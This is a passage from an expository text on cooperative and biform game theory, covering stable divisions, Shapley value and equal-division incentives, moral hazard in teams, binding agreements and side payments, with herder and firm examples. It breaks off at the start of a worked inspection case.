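The earlier result for convex games also applies to δ. If δ is convex, then for any order of arrival, giving each player what they add to the benefit is a stable division. To see why, take any group S. Each member of S arrives to find the earlier members of S already there, and perhaps some other players too. By convexity, the member adds at least as much to everyone already there as they would to the earlier members of S alone. The members of S therefore receive at least δ(S,x) in total.

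When every pair of herders saves 6, convexity requires the trio to save 12, but a total of 9 is enough for the core to be non-empty. With a total of 9, the only stable division is 3 each. No order of arrival produces this division, because the first herder to arrive always adds 0, the second 6 and the third 3.

Bando and colleagues study games in which convexity can fail only between two coalitions that differ by exchanging one member for another. They call these games 3-distant convex. A player's contribution may then fall when a group gains one member, but not when it gains two or more. They prove that the core of such a game is non-empty exactly when

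v(N,x) ≥ [1/(n − 1)] · Σ v(N∖{i}, x), summing over all players i,

where N∖{i} is the group of everyone except i. The payoffs cancel again, so one can replace v with δ. An equivalent condition is that the amounts the players would each add by arriving last must sum to at least the total. Each herder would add 2 by arriving last, and 6 is less than 8.

A larger group can pass this test even when smaller groups inside it fail. In one of their examples, groups of two or three save 3 and all four players save 6. The players could be firms that share delivery lorries, each with room for two firms' goods. Among three firms, one is always left without a partner, so the required total is 4.50, more than the 3 they save, and the core is empty. Among four firms, everyone has a partner, the required total is 6, which is exactly what they save, and equal shares of 1.50 are stable.

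Whether a stable division exists also depends on how the saving varies with a group's size. If every group of two or more saves the same fixed amount F, a stable division among three players would require 1.5F, but they save only F. Suppose instead that three firms produce 3, 2 and 1 units, and any group of two or more saves 1 on each of its units. The pairs save 5, 4 and 3, and all three firms together save 6. For no pair to gain by leaving, the firms must receive at least (5 + 4 + 3)/2 = 6 in total, which is exactly what they save. The only stable division therefore gives them 3, 2 and 1, the savings on their own units. The Shapley value gives them 2.50, 2 and 1.50, which is unstable because firms 1 and 2 would get 4.50 together but could save 5 by themselves.

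Bando and colleagues also apply their theorem to mergers between firms that set prices for similar products. Each merged group reduces its cost per unit by a fixed amount ε. They assume that outsiders do as much harm as they can and that each coalition chooses its own prices, so a coalition's value includes coordination gains as well as synergy. Without cost savings, the game is convex. In their four-firm example, where the cost per unit is 2 before any merger, the game stays convex for ε up to about 0.80 and 3-distant convex up to about 1.68.

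At ε = 1, the firms add 0.92, 4.70, 4.39 and 5.99 as they join in turn. The second firm adds more than the third because it brings the cost saving into effect, while the third only extends it. Convexity therefore fails, but the core is not empty. Bando and colleagues show that an equal split of the total profit is always stable in this market, whatever the savings. Here the gains from setting prices together are large enough to compensate for the uneven synergy. At a fixed profile there are no such gains, so the grand coalition's own benefit has to cover everything that its subgroups could claim.

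More synergy can therefore make cooperation less stable. If each pair of herders could save only 5, equal shares of the 8 would give every pair 5.33, and nobody would have a reason to leave. Suppose the herders then find a cheaper way for two flocks to share a shepherd, which raises each pair's saving to 6 but does nothing for three flocks. No group saves less than before, but no division of the 23 is stable any longer.

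## Finding which strategies are played

Once the herders have agreed on an allocation rule, each decides how many animals to keep based on their payment a_i(x). The solutions of the biform game are the Nash equilibria under these payments, so they depend on both the rule and the cooperation benefit.

### What a player loses by deviating

Under the Shapley value, players keep their own payoffs and share the cooperation benefit. Let s_i(x) be player i's Shapley share of δ at x, so that the payment is f_i(x) + s_i(x). A profile x is then an equilibrium exactly when

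f_i(y) − f_i(x) ≤ s_i(x) − s_i(y)

for every player i and every profile y that differs from x only in player i's strategy. The left side is the increase in the player's own payoff from deviating. The right side is the share of the cooperation benefit that the player gives up.

Only differences in δ matter. If δ is the same at x and y, the right side is zero and the condition is the ordinary one for a Nash equilibrium, however large the benefit. The same holds if δ depends only on what the other players do, because player i cannot influence it. Levando's membership bonus was the same for High and Low, so both players still chose High.

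How much a player loses by deviating also depends on how many players share the benefit. Two players split it equally, so one whose deviation destroys it loses only half. If a benefit requires all n players, each gets 1/n of it, so it must be at least n times the gain from deviating to make deviation unprofitable. Ten herders who could each gain 2 by overgrazing would need a benefit of at least 20.

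If smaller groups can also earn a benefit, the allocation rule can affect which strategies are played. For example, the three herders save 6 if two of them share a shepherd and 8 if all three do. Suppose that a herder who overgrazes can no longer share, while the other two still save 6. If no one overgrazes, each herder's share is 2.67 under both the Shapley value and equal surplus division. If one herder overgrazes, that herder's share falls to 0 under the Shapley value but only to 2 under equal surplus division, which here gives each herder a third of the total saving. The Shapley value therefore deters overgrazing that would gain a herder up to 2.67, while equal surplus division deters it only up to a gain of 0.67.

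### Thresholds in the grazing game

For two herders, let δ_RR be the cooperation benefit if both restrain, δ_M the benefit if only one overgrazes, and δ_OO the benefit if both overgraze. Under the Shapley value the payments are:

| | Herder 2 restrains | Herder 2 overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1 restrains** | 10 + ½δ_RR, 10 + ½δ_RR | ½δ_M, 12 + ½δ_M |
| **Herder 1 overgrazes** | 12 + ½δ_M, ½δ_M | 5 + ½δ_OO, 5 + ½δ_OO |

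A herder who abandons joint restraint gains 2 in payoff, so half of the lost benefit must be at least 2 to deter the switch. A herder who abandons joint overgrazing loses 5 in payoff, so the switch is worthwhile only if half of the added benefit is more than 5.

| Profile | Condition for an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Both restrain | δ_RR − δ_M ≥ 4 |
| Both overgraze | δ_M − δ_OO ≤ 10 |
| Only one overgrazes | δ_RR − δ_M ≤ 4 and δ_M − δ_OO ≥ 10 |

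In the earlier example, the herders save 6 by sharing a shepherd only if both restrain, so δ_RR = 6 and the other two benefits are zero. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is joint overgrazing, because a herder who restrains alone gets 0 instead of 5.

Which of the two equilibria the herders reach depends on what they expect of each other. If herder 1 thinks that herder 2 will restrain with probability p, restraint pays 13p on average and overgrazing pays 12p + 5(1 − p). Restraint is better only if p is above 5/6. In general, with a benefit only at joint restraint, p must be above

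10 / (6 + δ_RR).

At the threshold benefit of 4, restraint is a best response only if a herder is certain that the other will restrain too. At a benefit of 14, a probability of one half is enough. If the herders can talk, a benefit of 6 may be sufficient, because both prefer a payoff of 13 to one of 5 and neither gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps.

To rule out joint overgrazing, the benefit when only one herder restrains must exceed the benefit when both overgraze by more than 10. A shared shepherd who can manage only small flocks is unlikely to provide this. Joint restraint is the only equilibrium if, for example, δ_OO = 0, δ_M = 11 and δ_RR = 16. If the other herder restrains, a herder then gets 18 by restraining and 17.50 by overgrazing. If the other overgrazes, a herder gets 5.50 by restraining and 5 by overgrazing.

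### A potential for the new game

Larger games may have no equilibrium in which nobody randomises. One way to show that a game has one is to find a potential, a single function of the strategy profile that rises by exactly the amount a deviating player gains. Nobody can gain by deviating from a profile that maximises the potential, so every finite game with a potential has at least one such equilibrium. Ui (2000) proves in *A Shapley value representation of potential games* that a game has a potential exactly when its payoffs are the Shapley values of a particular class of cooperative games, one for each strategy profile.

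The original grazing game has a potential of 0 at joint restraint, 2 if one herder overgrazes and 7 if both do. The first step up is the gain of 2 for the herder who starts overgrazing, and the second is the gain of 5 for the herder who follows. For cooperative games, Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, define a function of the same name, and a player's marginal contribution to it is the Shapley value. For two herders it is simply half the cooperation benefit. Adding the two functions gives a potential for the new game:

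| Profile | Potential | With δ_RR = 6 only |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | ½δ_RR | 3 |
| One overgrazes | 2 + ½δ_M | 2 |
| Both overgraze | 7 + ½δ_OO | 7 |

With a benefit of δ_RR = 6, the potential is higher at joint restraint and at joint overgrazing than at the profiles reached when one herder switches strategy, so both are equilibria. The potential is highest at joint overgrazing. It would be highest at joint restraint only if δ_RR were above 14, which is also the threshold above which a herder who thinks the other is equally likely to restrain or overgraze would choose restraint.

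The addition works for any number of players if the original game has a potential and each coalition's benefit depends only on its members' strategies. If outsiders' strategies also affect a coalition's benefit, the new game may have no potential, and the players may not settle on fixed strategies.

### When paying by contribution changes nothing

Xiang and colleagues call an allocation rule marginalist if it ranks the profiles for each player in the same order as the player's original payoffs:

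a_i(x) ≤ a_i(y) exactly when f_i(x) ≤ f_i(y), for every player i and all profiles x and y.

Xiang and colleagues prove that under a marginalist rule the solutions of the biform game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. Whether a player wants to deviate depends only on that player's ranking of the profiles, which the rule leaves unchanged. They conclude that dividing the proceeds strictly by contribution, for example by the Shapley value, cannot promote cooperation.

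The proposition is correct, but the Shapley value does not always satisfy its hypothesis. If δ is zero, the Shapley value pays each player f_i(x), so it is marginalist and the herders overgraze. If the herders save 6 by restraining together, herder 1's original payoff is higher from overgrazing alone than from joint restraint (12 against 10), but the Shapley payment is lower (12 against 13). Joint restraint is therefore an equilibrium, even though the herders divide by contribution.

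Xiang and colleagues give a condition, which they call payoff dominance, under which the Shapley value is marginalist. It requires a player's contribution to every coalition to be larger at profiles where the player's payoff is larger. Their printed definition measures contributions to the payoff sum u, but every game would satisfy that version because a player always contributes exactly f_i(x) to u. The definition makes sense only with v in place of u. They add that the condition holds if δ is constant or if a player's contributions to δ also rise with the player's payoff.

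In the grazing game these two cases are equivalent. Herder 1's payoff is highest when only herder 1 overgrazes and lowest when only herder 2 does. If the benefit δ never falls as herder 1's payoff rises, it must be at least as large when only herder 1 overgrazes as when only herder 2 does. The same condition on herder 2's payoff requires the reverse, so δ is equal at these two profiles. Both herders rank the other two profiles between them, so δ is the same at all four. Any benefit that is larger for joint restraint than for overgrazing therefore violates the condition.

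A rule can leave the equilibria unchanged without being marginalist. Suppose two large flocks bring a benefit of 12 because the herders can then sell directly to an exporter. Each herder now gets 11 from joint overgrazing and 10 from joint restraint, which reverses the original order. But overgrazing is still the better choice whatever the other herder does, so the only equilibrium is unchanged. This is possible because an equilibrium depends only on comparisons between profiles that differ in one player's strategy, whereas the definition of a marginalist rule compares all profiles.

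Payoff dominance covers only profiles at which a player's payoffs differ, so ties can also cause problems. Suppose a player earns 5 from either of two strategies, and only the second brings a cooperation benefit. Both strategies can be part of an equilibrium in the original game, but after the division the player strictly prefers the second.

### When equal division leads to the highest total

Xiang and colleagues call a rule egalitarian if no player's payment falls when the grand coalition's value rises:

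if v(N,x) ≥ v(N,y), then a_i(x) ≥ a_i(y) for every player i.

Their second proposition, as printed, is that under an egalitarian rule any profile that maximises v(N,x) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and therefore also a solution of the biform game. The claim about the original game is false. Without a cooperation benefit, joint restraint has the highest total, 20, but it is not an equilibrium of the original grazing game. Their proof establishes only that the profile is an equilibrium of the game with the new payments. At a profile with the highest total, each player already gets the most the rule can give them, so nobody can gain by deviating.

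With equal division and no benefit, the herders' payments are:

| | Herder 2 restrains | Herder 2 overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1 restrains** | 10, 10 | 6, 6 |
| **Herder 1 overgrazes** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |

Restraint is now better whatever the other herder does, so joint restraint is the only equilibrium. Xiang and colleagues add that, without a cooperation benefit, the profile with the highest total is Pareto optimal, meaning no other profile gives one player more without giving another less. This is correct, but the inequalities in their printed definition point the wrong way.

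Equal division can also have equilibria whose total is below the maximum. Suppose the herders save 3 by buying fodder in bulk, but only if both keep large flocks. Joint overgrazing is then worth 13, or 6.50 each. If one herder switches to restraint, the total falls to 12 and each gets 6. Joint overgrazing is therefore an equilibrium, although joint restraint would give each herder 10. Under equal division, a profile is an equilibrium if no player can raise the total by changing only their own strategy, even if players could raise it by changing together.

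Brandenburger and Stuart exclude this case with No Coordination, one of three conditions they use to guarantee efficient play in their biform games. It requires that if a player's switch from one strategy to another raises the total for some choice of strategies by the others, it raises the total for every choice. The fodder example violates this condition, because switching to restraint raises the total from 12 to 20 if the other herder restrains but lowers it from 13 to 12 if the other overgrazes.

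If the condition holds, every equilibrium under equal division has the highest possible total. The players can move from any equilibrium to a profile with the highest total by switching strategies one at a time. No single switch raises the total at the equilibrium, so by the condition none of these switches raises it at any later step. The highest total is therefore no greater than the total at the equilibrium.

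The other two conditions are Adding Up and No Externalities. Adding Up means that the players' marginal contributions to the grand coalition sum to its value, so each player can receive what they add. No Externalities means that a player's strategy does not affect what everyone else could create without them. When both hold, a player's gain from switching strategies equals the group's gain. The original grazing game meets Adding Up but not No Externalities. By overgrazing, herder 1 lowers the total from 20 to 12, but also lowers what herder 2 could create alone from 10 to 0. Herder 1's marginal contribution therefore rises from 10 to 12, although the group loses 8.

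### Fixed shares and idle partners

Despite its name, an egalitarian rule can divide the total in any fixed percentages, such as 70 and 30, because both payments then rise with the total. It can even give everything to herder 1. Joint restraint is still an equilibrium under this rule, but herder 2 gets 0 whatever happens and has no reason to avoid overgrazing. The profile at which only herder 2 overgrazes is therefore also an equilibrium, with a total of 12.

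Equal division can also fail to determine how much each player does. Xiang and colleagues show this in a version of the pasture where the herders can choose any number of sheep. For example, suppose herder i earns q_i(12 − q_1 − q_2) from a flock of q_i, measured in hundreds. Without an agreement, each keeps 4 and earns 16. The total is highest, at 36, when the two flocks add up to 6. Under equal division each herder then gets 18, and every pair of flocks with this sum is an equilibrium, including 3 and 3 or 6 and 0.

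Xiang and colleagues warn that equal shares may therefore lead people to "lie flat", a Chinese expression for doing as little as possible, and compare this with the communal meals of the Great Leap Forward. In the example, the cost of keeping the sheep comes out of the shared proceeds, so a herder who keeps all 6 gives up nothing and equal shares do no harm. The problem becomes serious when people bear the burden of their own work and the accounts do not record it.

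### Effort that the accounts do not show

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies partners who can see their joint output but not each other's effort. Suppose two partners choose efforts a_1 and a_2, produce 8(a_1 + a_2), and each bear a private cost equal to the square of their own effort. The best effort for the pair is 4 each, which produces 64 at a total cost of 32 and leaves a surplus of 32. If they share the output equally, each partner gets 4 for every extra unit of effort and so chooses an effort of 2. They then produce 32 at a total cost of 8, and the surplus is 24.

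No other way of dividing the output can sustain an effort of 4. If one partner cuts their effort from 4 to 3.9, they save 0.79 in effort and output falls by 0.80. To deter this, that partner's payment must fall by at least 0.79. But the partner who slacked can't be identified from the output, so both payments must fall by at least 0.79. That is a total of at least 1.58, while payments that always add up to the output can fall by a total of only 0.80.

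The proof in Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) extends this argument to any number of partners and to payment rules that jump at some level of output. It assumes that output rises smoothly with each partner's effort at a rate that does not increase, that the cost of effort rises at a rate that does not decrease, and that everyone should put in some effort. For n partners, total payments would have to fall by about n times the loss of output.

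Changing the percentages does not help either. Iwata shows in *Team production and constant share* that no rule that divides all the output does better than constant shares. In the example, every split into two positive shares leads to a total effort of 4 and an output of 32. A split of 75 and 25 leads to efforts of 3 and 1, which cost 10, compared with 8 under equal shares. Equal shares are therefore the best way to divide all the output, but the partners still lose a quarter of the possible surplus.

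Xiang and colleagues' second proposition is consistent with this result because it assumes that the players' pooled payoffs already include every cost. If effort is private, each partner maximises their payment minus their own effort cost, and the profile that is best for the group is no longer an equilibrium.

Holmstrom's remedy is to not always divide the whole output among the partners. In Border's simple version, each partner receives a fixed sum if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example, the partners could each get 20 if they produce at least 64. If both put in an effort of 4, each keeps 4 after their effort cost, while a partner who does less gets at most 0. The remaining 24 goes to somebody else. The partners may still fail, because if one does nothing, the other would have to put in an effort of 8, at a cost of 64, to reach the target.

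The partners would also want to cancel the contract if they produced 63, since they could then share the 63 instead of losing it. They therefore need an outsider who is entitled to the money. Holmstrom concludes that this gives firms whose ownership and labour are partly separate an advantage over partnerships that share everything. But the allocation rules in the earlier sections cannot use this remedy, because they always divide v(N,x) in full.

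The rule in *How to share it out* (2017) divides the whole output among the partners and still leads to efficient effort, provided that the contract can refer to some measure of their efforts, such as a ranking. For example, suppose the two partners share the output equally, but the one ranked second pays 32 to the one ranked first. If a partner's chance of coming first equals their share of the total effort, both choose an effort of 4. A more accurate ranking allows a smaller payment. If the chances are proportional to the squares of the efforts, 16 is enough.

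Hidden information also limits the choice of allocation rule. If the herders can hide sheep from one another, they may be unable to apply the Shapley value and have to use equal division instead, which requires knowing only the total.

### Signing before anyone chooses

Equal division also requires a herder who overgrazes alone to hand over 6 of the 12 they earn. If that herder can refuse, the original payoffs return and both herders overgraze. The rule therefore has to bind them before they choose their strategies. Xiang and colleagues accept this, and mention a contract or the orders of a higher authority as ways to make an agreement binding.

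Identical herders would both sign, since each expects 10 with the contract and 5 without it, but unequal herders may not. Suppose two herders earn 9 and 1 when both overgraze, and 16 in total when both restrain. Equal division gives each 8, so the first herder refuses to sign. Fixed shares of 75 and 25 percent would give them 12 and 4, so both would gain. The proposition about egalitarian rules still applies, because fixed shares meet the definition. Unequal starting positions are therefore a reason to change the shares, which the herders can do without losing the incentive to restrain.

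With three or more players, some may gain by staying out of the contract. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, model negotiations in which all players start together and any group can leave for good. Members of a group can bind one another but not other groups, and the groups then play a Nash equilibrium. Before leaving, a group considers whether it, or the players it leaves behind, will split up further. Ray and Vohra find that with at least three players even binding agreements can be inefficient, and that this does not depend on special payoffs. Two-player games are an exception, since a player who leaves faces only one other player.

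One application is a market of identical firms that choose their outputs. The outcome is inefficient with 5, 6, 7 or 8 firms, and there is an efficient agreement for every other number up to 9. The earlier example, where the price is 12 minus total output, illustrates why the outcome is inefficient with five firms. Their joint monopoly profit is 36, so at least one firm gets no more than 7.20. Suppose that this firm leaves.

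| Grouping after one firm leaves | Firm that left | Each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| The other four stay together | 16 | 4 |
| The other four form two pairs | 9 | 4.50 |
| All five firms are separate | 4 | 4 |

The other four firms earn more as two pairs than as a group of four. Neither pair wants to split, because the other pair would then split too and every firm would earn 4. The firm that left can therefore count on 9, which is more than 7.20. The three groups earn 27 in total, a quarter less than the monopoly profit, although nothing prevents the firms from signing a contract.

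### Agreements without an enforcer

Chen asks when a coalition's members will keep an agreement that no court enforces. Each member compares their share with what they could get by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. The coalition can satisfy everyone only if these deviation payoffs add up to no more than its joint payoff.

The herders fail this test. Each could get 12 by overgrazing while the other restrains, so joint restraint would have to give them 24 in total to remove both herders' incentive to overgraze, and it gives them 20. A cooperation benefit of 4 at joint restraint would make up the difference. The threshold is the same under the Shapley value because, when a deviator loses the whole benefit, the two herders' equilibrium conditions add up to Chen's condition.

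When players have unequal temptations, the Shapley value can leave one of them a reason to deviate even if Chen's condition holds. Suppose one herder could gain 4 by breaking the agreement, the other could gain nothing, and the cooperation benefit is 5. The benefit covers the total temptation, but the Shapley value gives the first herder only 2.50 of the benefit. To remove the reason to deviate, the herders would have to give the first herder at least 4.

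In another of Chen's examples, three hunters can catch one buffalo, but only if all three take part. If one of them tells a thief where it is, the thief will steal it and leave the informer half. Chen counts the whole buffalo as each hunter's deviation payoff, because the informer and the thief together gain that much. Even if only the informer's half is counted, the three payoffs add up to one and a half buffaloes, which is more than the hunters have to share, so they cannot trust one another under any division.

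Members can also keep to their strategies and then refuse to share. Anyone whose agreed share is less than the payoff they already hold may keep the difference. How much this matters depends on the sharing rule. Under the Shapley value, the herders only have to settle the shepherd's wage between them. Under equal division, a lone overgrazer would have to give up half of what they earned.

Chen considers two ways to prevent a refusal. In the first, the coalition collects everything its members earn and pays out the shares afterwards. The herders could sell all their sheep through one account. A herder who overgrazes would then get neither the 12 nor their share. But the herders need someone they can trust to run the account.

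The second way is to pay the shares in advance, so that nobody has to hand anything over later. But a member may then be tempted to take the advance and break the agreement. Suppose two players earn 12 and 8 if they keep an agreement, and either could get 9 by breaking it. Chen's rule gives each player their deviation payoff plus half of what is left, so each should get 10, and player 1 pays player 2 an advance of 2. Player 2 can then get 11 by breaking the agreement, and player 1 only 7. The same rule now gives player 2 a share of 12, which requires an advance of 4. That raises player 2's deviation payoff to 13 and their share to 14, and the increases never end.

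Chen proves that if every coalition pays its equilibrium shares in advance, the game in general has no equilibrium in which coalitions form. The exception is a coalition whose members already earn exactly their shares, so it has nothing to pay in advance.

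## Adding side payments and outside subsidies

Chen's advance payments and a government grant can both change what players do. Other members fund Chen's payments, so the group as a whole is no richer. A grant does make the group richer, but someone outside it pays.

### Where the money comes from

Let σ(S,x) be the synergy of coalition S at profile x, and g(S,x) the outside subsidy it receives. Then

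δ(S,x) = σ(S,x) + g(S,x).

Players may also pay one another. Each side payment is one player's income and another player's expense, so side payments cancel when we add up what everyone receives:

Σ a_i(x) = u(N,x) + σ(N,x) + g(N,x), summing over all players.

For example, two herders who show restraint each earn 10 after paying 6 for a shepherd. If they share one shepherd and herder 1 pays the whole wage, herder 1 still has 10 and herder 2 has 16. If herder 2 then gives herder 1 a side payment of 3, both have 13 and the total is still 26.

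Side payments cancel only within a group that includes both the payer and the recipient. For herder 1 alone, a payment of 3 from herder 2 counts the same as a subsidy of 3 from the government. A contract that fixes side payments in advance therefore changes each herder's value alone at a profile, but not their combined value.

The single δ that Xiang and colleagues use does not distort predictions of what players will do, because a herder responds the same way to money from either source. But the source matters when judging the result. Suppose the benefit of 12 for two large flocks came from government payments to the herders for producing more meat, instead of from direct sales to an exporter.

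| Profile | Payoff sum | Synergy | Subsidy | Herders receive | Total after the cost of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Both overgraze, with the exporter | 10 | 12 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Both overgraze, with the government payment | 10 | 0 | 12 | 22 | 10 |

In both overgrazing cases, δ is 12 and v(N,x) is 22. Under equal division each herder gets 11, more than the 10 from joint restraint, so both prefer the joint overgrazing equilibrium. This is the best use of the pasture with the exporter, but with the government payment, taxpayers spend 12 to make the herders together 2 better off than under joint restraint.

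To compare profiles for society as a whole, one can use

W(x) = u(N,x) + σ(N,x) + e(x),

where e(x) is the effect of the players' choices on everyone else, not counting the subsidy. The subsidy itself drops out, because outsiders lose what the players gain. It may still be worthwhile if it moves the players to a profile with a higher W. If larger flocks made meat cheaper and this was worth more than 10 to consumers, joint overgrazing would be better than joint restraint even without the exporter.

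### Promises between players

Suppose each herder promises to pay the other t if the other restrains. The payoffs become:

| | Herder 2 restrains | Herder 2 overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1 restrains** | 10, 10 | t, 12 − t |
| **Herder 1 overgrazes** | 12 − t, t | 5, 5 |

When both restrain, the two payments cancel. Joint restraint is an equilibrium if 10 ≥ 12 − t, so t must be at least 2. Joint overgrazing also remains an equilibrium until t exceeds 5, because a herder who restrains alone gets t instead of 5. Above 5, each herder does better by restraining whatever the other does, so the promises lead to joint restraint at no net cost to either. With a shared shepherd who works only for two small flocks, joint overgrazing always remains an equilibrium.

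The same payoffs result if each herder instead agrees to pay the other a penalty of t for his own overgrazing. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) traces the version with rewards to Andreoni and Varian (1999) and the version with penalties to Qin (2008). The two versions differ when one herder is more tempted to overgraze than the other. Suppose herder 1 could gain 4 by overgrazing alone and herder 2 could gain nothing. With rewards, herder 2 has to pay herder 1 at least 4 for restraint and receives no payment in return. With penalties, herder 1 agrees to pay herder 2 a penalty of 4 for overgrazing, and no money changes hands unless herder 1 overgrazes.

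Penalties paid to other players are less effective against groups, because members of a group that breaks the agreement together pay part of the penalties to one another. Suppose three herders have these payoffs:

| Herders who overgraze | Each of them earns | Each of the others earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 30 |
| One | 13 | 8 | 29 |
| Two | 14 | 0 | 28 |
| Three | 5 | – | 15 |

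A herder gains at most 6 by overgrazing, so a penalty of 7 deters any herder from overgrazing alone. Suppose two herders decide together to overgraze, and each one's penalty is split equally between the other two herders. Each of the pair earns 14, pays 7 and receives 3.50 from the partner, which leaves 10.50, more than the 10 from keeping the agreement. If the penalties leave the group instead, each of the pair is left with only 7.

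Fligler calls such an arrangement a losing contract. Players who break the agreement forfeit some of their own money, and no other player receives it. Each player's forfeit has to exceed the most they could gain by breaking the agreement, whatever the others do. In the two-herder game, that means more than 5. One herder's forfeit can be smaller, as long as it is more than 2, because if herder 1 stands to lose more than 5, herder 1 will restrain. Herder 2 then gets 10 for restraining, or 12 minus the forfeit for breaking the agreement.

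Fligler proves that in a class of prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players, suitable forfeits make cooperation the only equilibrium that no group can profitably leave. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is weakly dominant, not strictly dominant as Fligler says, because a signature makes no difference if someone else refuses. The forfeits must also be irrevocable. Otherwise the herders would want to cancel them after someone had overgrazed, just as Holmstrom's partners would want to cancel a contract that gives their output to an outsider.

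A nonnegative δ cannot represent a forfeit, because a forfeit reduces the total that the players receive. The simplest solution is to subtract the forfeit from the payoff f_i(x) of the player who loses it.

### What an outsider has to pay

A government or a charity that wants the herders to restrain can make the promises itself. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study an outsider who cannot change the rules, forbid strategies or charge the players, and can only promise them money that depends on the profile they choose. The outsider tries to make the desired strategy dominant for every player, meaning that it is never worse than any alternative and is better against at least one choice by the others. Each player can then choose it whatever they believe about the others.

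The least that the outsider has to pay to bring about a profile x is the sum of the players' temptations to leave it:

k(x) = Σ [ max f_i(y) − f_i(x) ], summing over all players,

where for each player i the maximum runs over x itself and the profiles y that differ from x only in player i's strategy.

For joint restraint this is 2 + 2 = 4. The outsider can promise each herder 2 if both restrain and 6 to a herder who restrains alone:

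| | Herder 2 restrains | Herder 2 overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1 restrains** | 12, 12 | 6, 12 |
| **Herder 1 overgrazes** | 12, 6 | 5, 5 |

Restraint is now as good as overgrazing if the other herder restrains and better if the other overgrazes. When both restrain, the outsider pays 4 in total and does not have to pay the 6. Paying each herder slightly more than 2 would break the tie. The herders' total income is 24, of which 20 comes from the pasture.

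No player gains by deviating from a Nash equilibrium, so its price is zero. Monderer and Tennenholtz illustrate this with two users who each choose a fast or a slow service. A user alone on a service earns 6 if it is fast and 4 if it is slow, and each user earns half as much if both choose the same service. An outsider promises 10 to user 1 if both choose the fast service, and 10 to user 2 if both choose the slow one. User 1 then does best with the fast service and user 2 with the slow one, whatever the other does, so they choose different services and the outsider pays nothing.

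An outsider can therefore help the herders at little cost if a shared shepherd already saves them 6 at joint restraint. Joint restraint and joint overgrazing are then both equilibria. If the outsider promises 6 to any herder who restrains alone, each herder does better by restraining whatever the other does, getting 13 rather than 12 if the other restrains and 6 rather than 5 if the other overgrazes. If the herders believe the promise, both restrain and the outsider pays nothing.

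The subsidy needed can exceed the gain from cooperation. In the three-firm market, a firm gains 4 by leaving the profile at which each firm produces 2 units. An outsider would therefore have to pay the three firms 12 in total to bring about the joint profit of 36, which is only 9 more than they earn by competing.

These results assume that the outsider can see what each player chose and that the players trust the outsider to pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that when the outsider would accept any one of several profiles, it is NP-hard to determine whether a given budget is enough, so no known method can do it quickly for all large games.

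### Would players offer the right promises?

Mutual promises can bring about joint restraint, but the herders may not make them. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study which promises players would choose. In their model, all players first simultaneously announce binding promises to pay one another amounts that depend on the strategy profile, then choose their strategies.

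In one example, two people can each contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, joint contribution becomes an equilibrium. But if player 2 keeps this promise, player 1 can do better by promising to pay 1.10 to player 2 for every unit that either of them contributes.

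| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 1.80, 2.20 | −0.10, 3.10 |
| **Player 1 does not** | 2.90, 0.10 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 now has no reason to contribute, and player 2 contributes alone. Player 1 earns 2.90 instead of 2, but their total payoff falls from 4 to 3. Player 2 could do the same to player 1, so the efficient promises are not an equilibrium.

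A player's solo payoff, as Jackson and Wilkie define it, is the most that player could secure if nobody else made promises. With two players, any outcome reached without randomising must give each player at least their solo payoff. In the public-goods game, each player's solo payoff is 3, but the two can earn at most 4 together.

The herders are in a better position because joint restraint gives each of them 10, more than either could get from a scheme of their own. If herder 1 overgrazes and pays herder 2 slightly more than 5 to restrain, herder 1 keeps slightly less than 7. Herder 1 can keep slightly less than 8 by paying slightly more than 2 for joint restraint and, to make this credible, promising herder 2 a large sum if herder 1 overgrazes. No other promise brings more than 8. Joint restraint also meets Jackson and Wilkie's full condition, which takes account of the promises that support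 the outcome. Here, the promises are that a herder who overgrazes alone pays the other 2.

Each herder has a solo payoff of 8, so any equilibrium in which they choose promises and strategies without randomising must give them at least 16 in total. Joint overgrazing brings 10 and overgrazing by one herder brings 12, so neither can be such an equilibrium. Allowing promises therefore removes the bad equilibrium of the grazing game, but it does not give the public good game an efficient one. Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, and the results differ because of how much one player can keep after paying the other to be exploited.

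The same test can show whether two firms will manage to share a monopoly. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce in a market where the price is 12 minus total output. One firm can commit to producing 7.2 units and pay the other slightly more than 5.76, the most the other could earn by competing, to stay out. The first firm keeps almost 28.80. Since either firm can do this, no split of the monopoly profit of 36 gives both firms enough to prevent it. If the firms choose prices instead of outputs, Jackson and Wilkie find that they can share the monopoly profit.

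Efficient outcomes are easier to support with three or more players. A player can commit to a strategy by promising to pay each of the others a large sum M if he deviates from it. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this commitment by promising to pay M back. With two recipients, a single recipient who wanted to cancel it would have to pay back 2M after receiving only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of the original game then survives, and that the players can also support any profile that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium. In the three-firm market, the firms can therefore earn 12 each, but they may also keep earning 9 each. The result depends on players making promises individually, since a group of all but one player could jointly cancel the remaining player's commitments. Two players can get the same advantage by depositing money with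 a third person who has no stake in the game.

Jackson and Wilkie argue that the timing of promises matters little as long as players can respond to one another. But according to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players can keep an efficient equilibrium in more cases if they take turns making binding offers than if they make them simultaneously.

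## Two worked cases: shared inspections and green investment

*Transforming Strategic Games into Biform Games* (Xiang, Luo and Yang, 2025) applies its model to two cases from the Chinese food industry, one on government departments that could inspect food together and one on companies that invest in greener production. In the inspection case each player has only two strategies, so one can work out every profile by hand.

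### Three departments and one inspection

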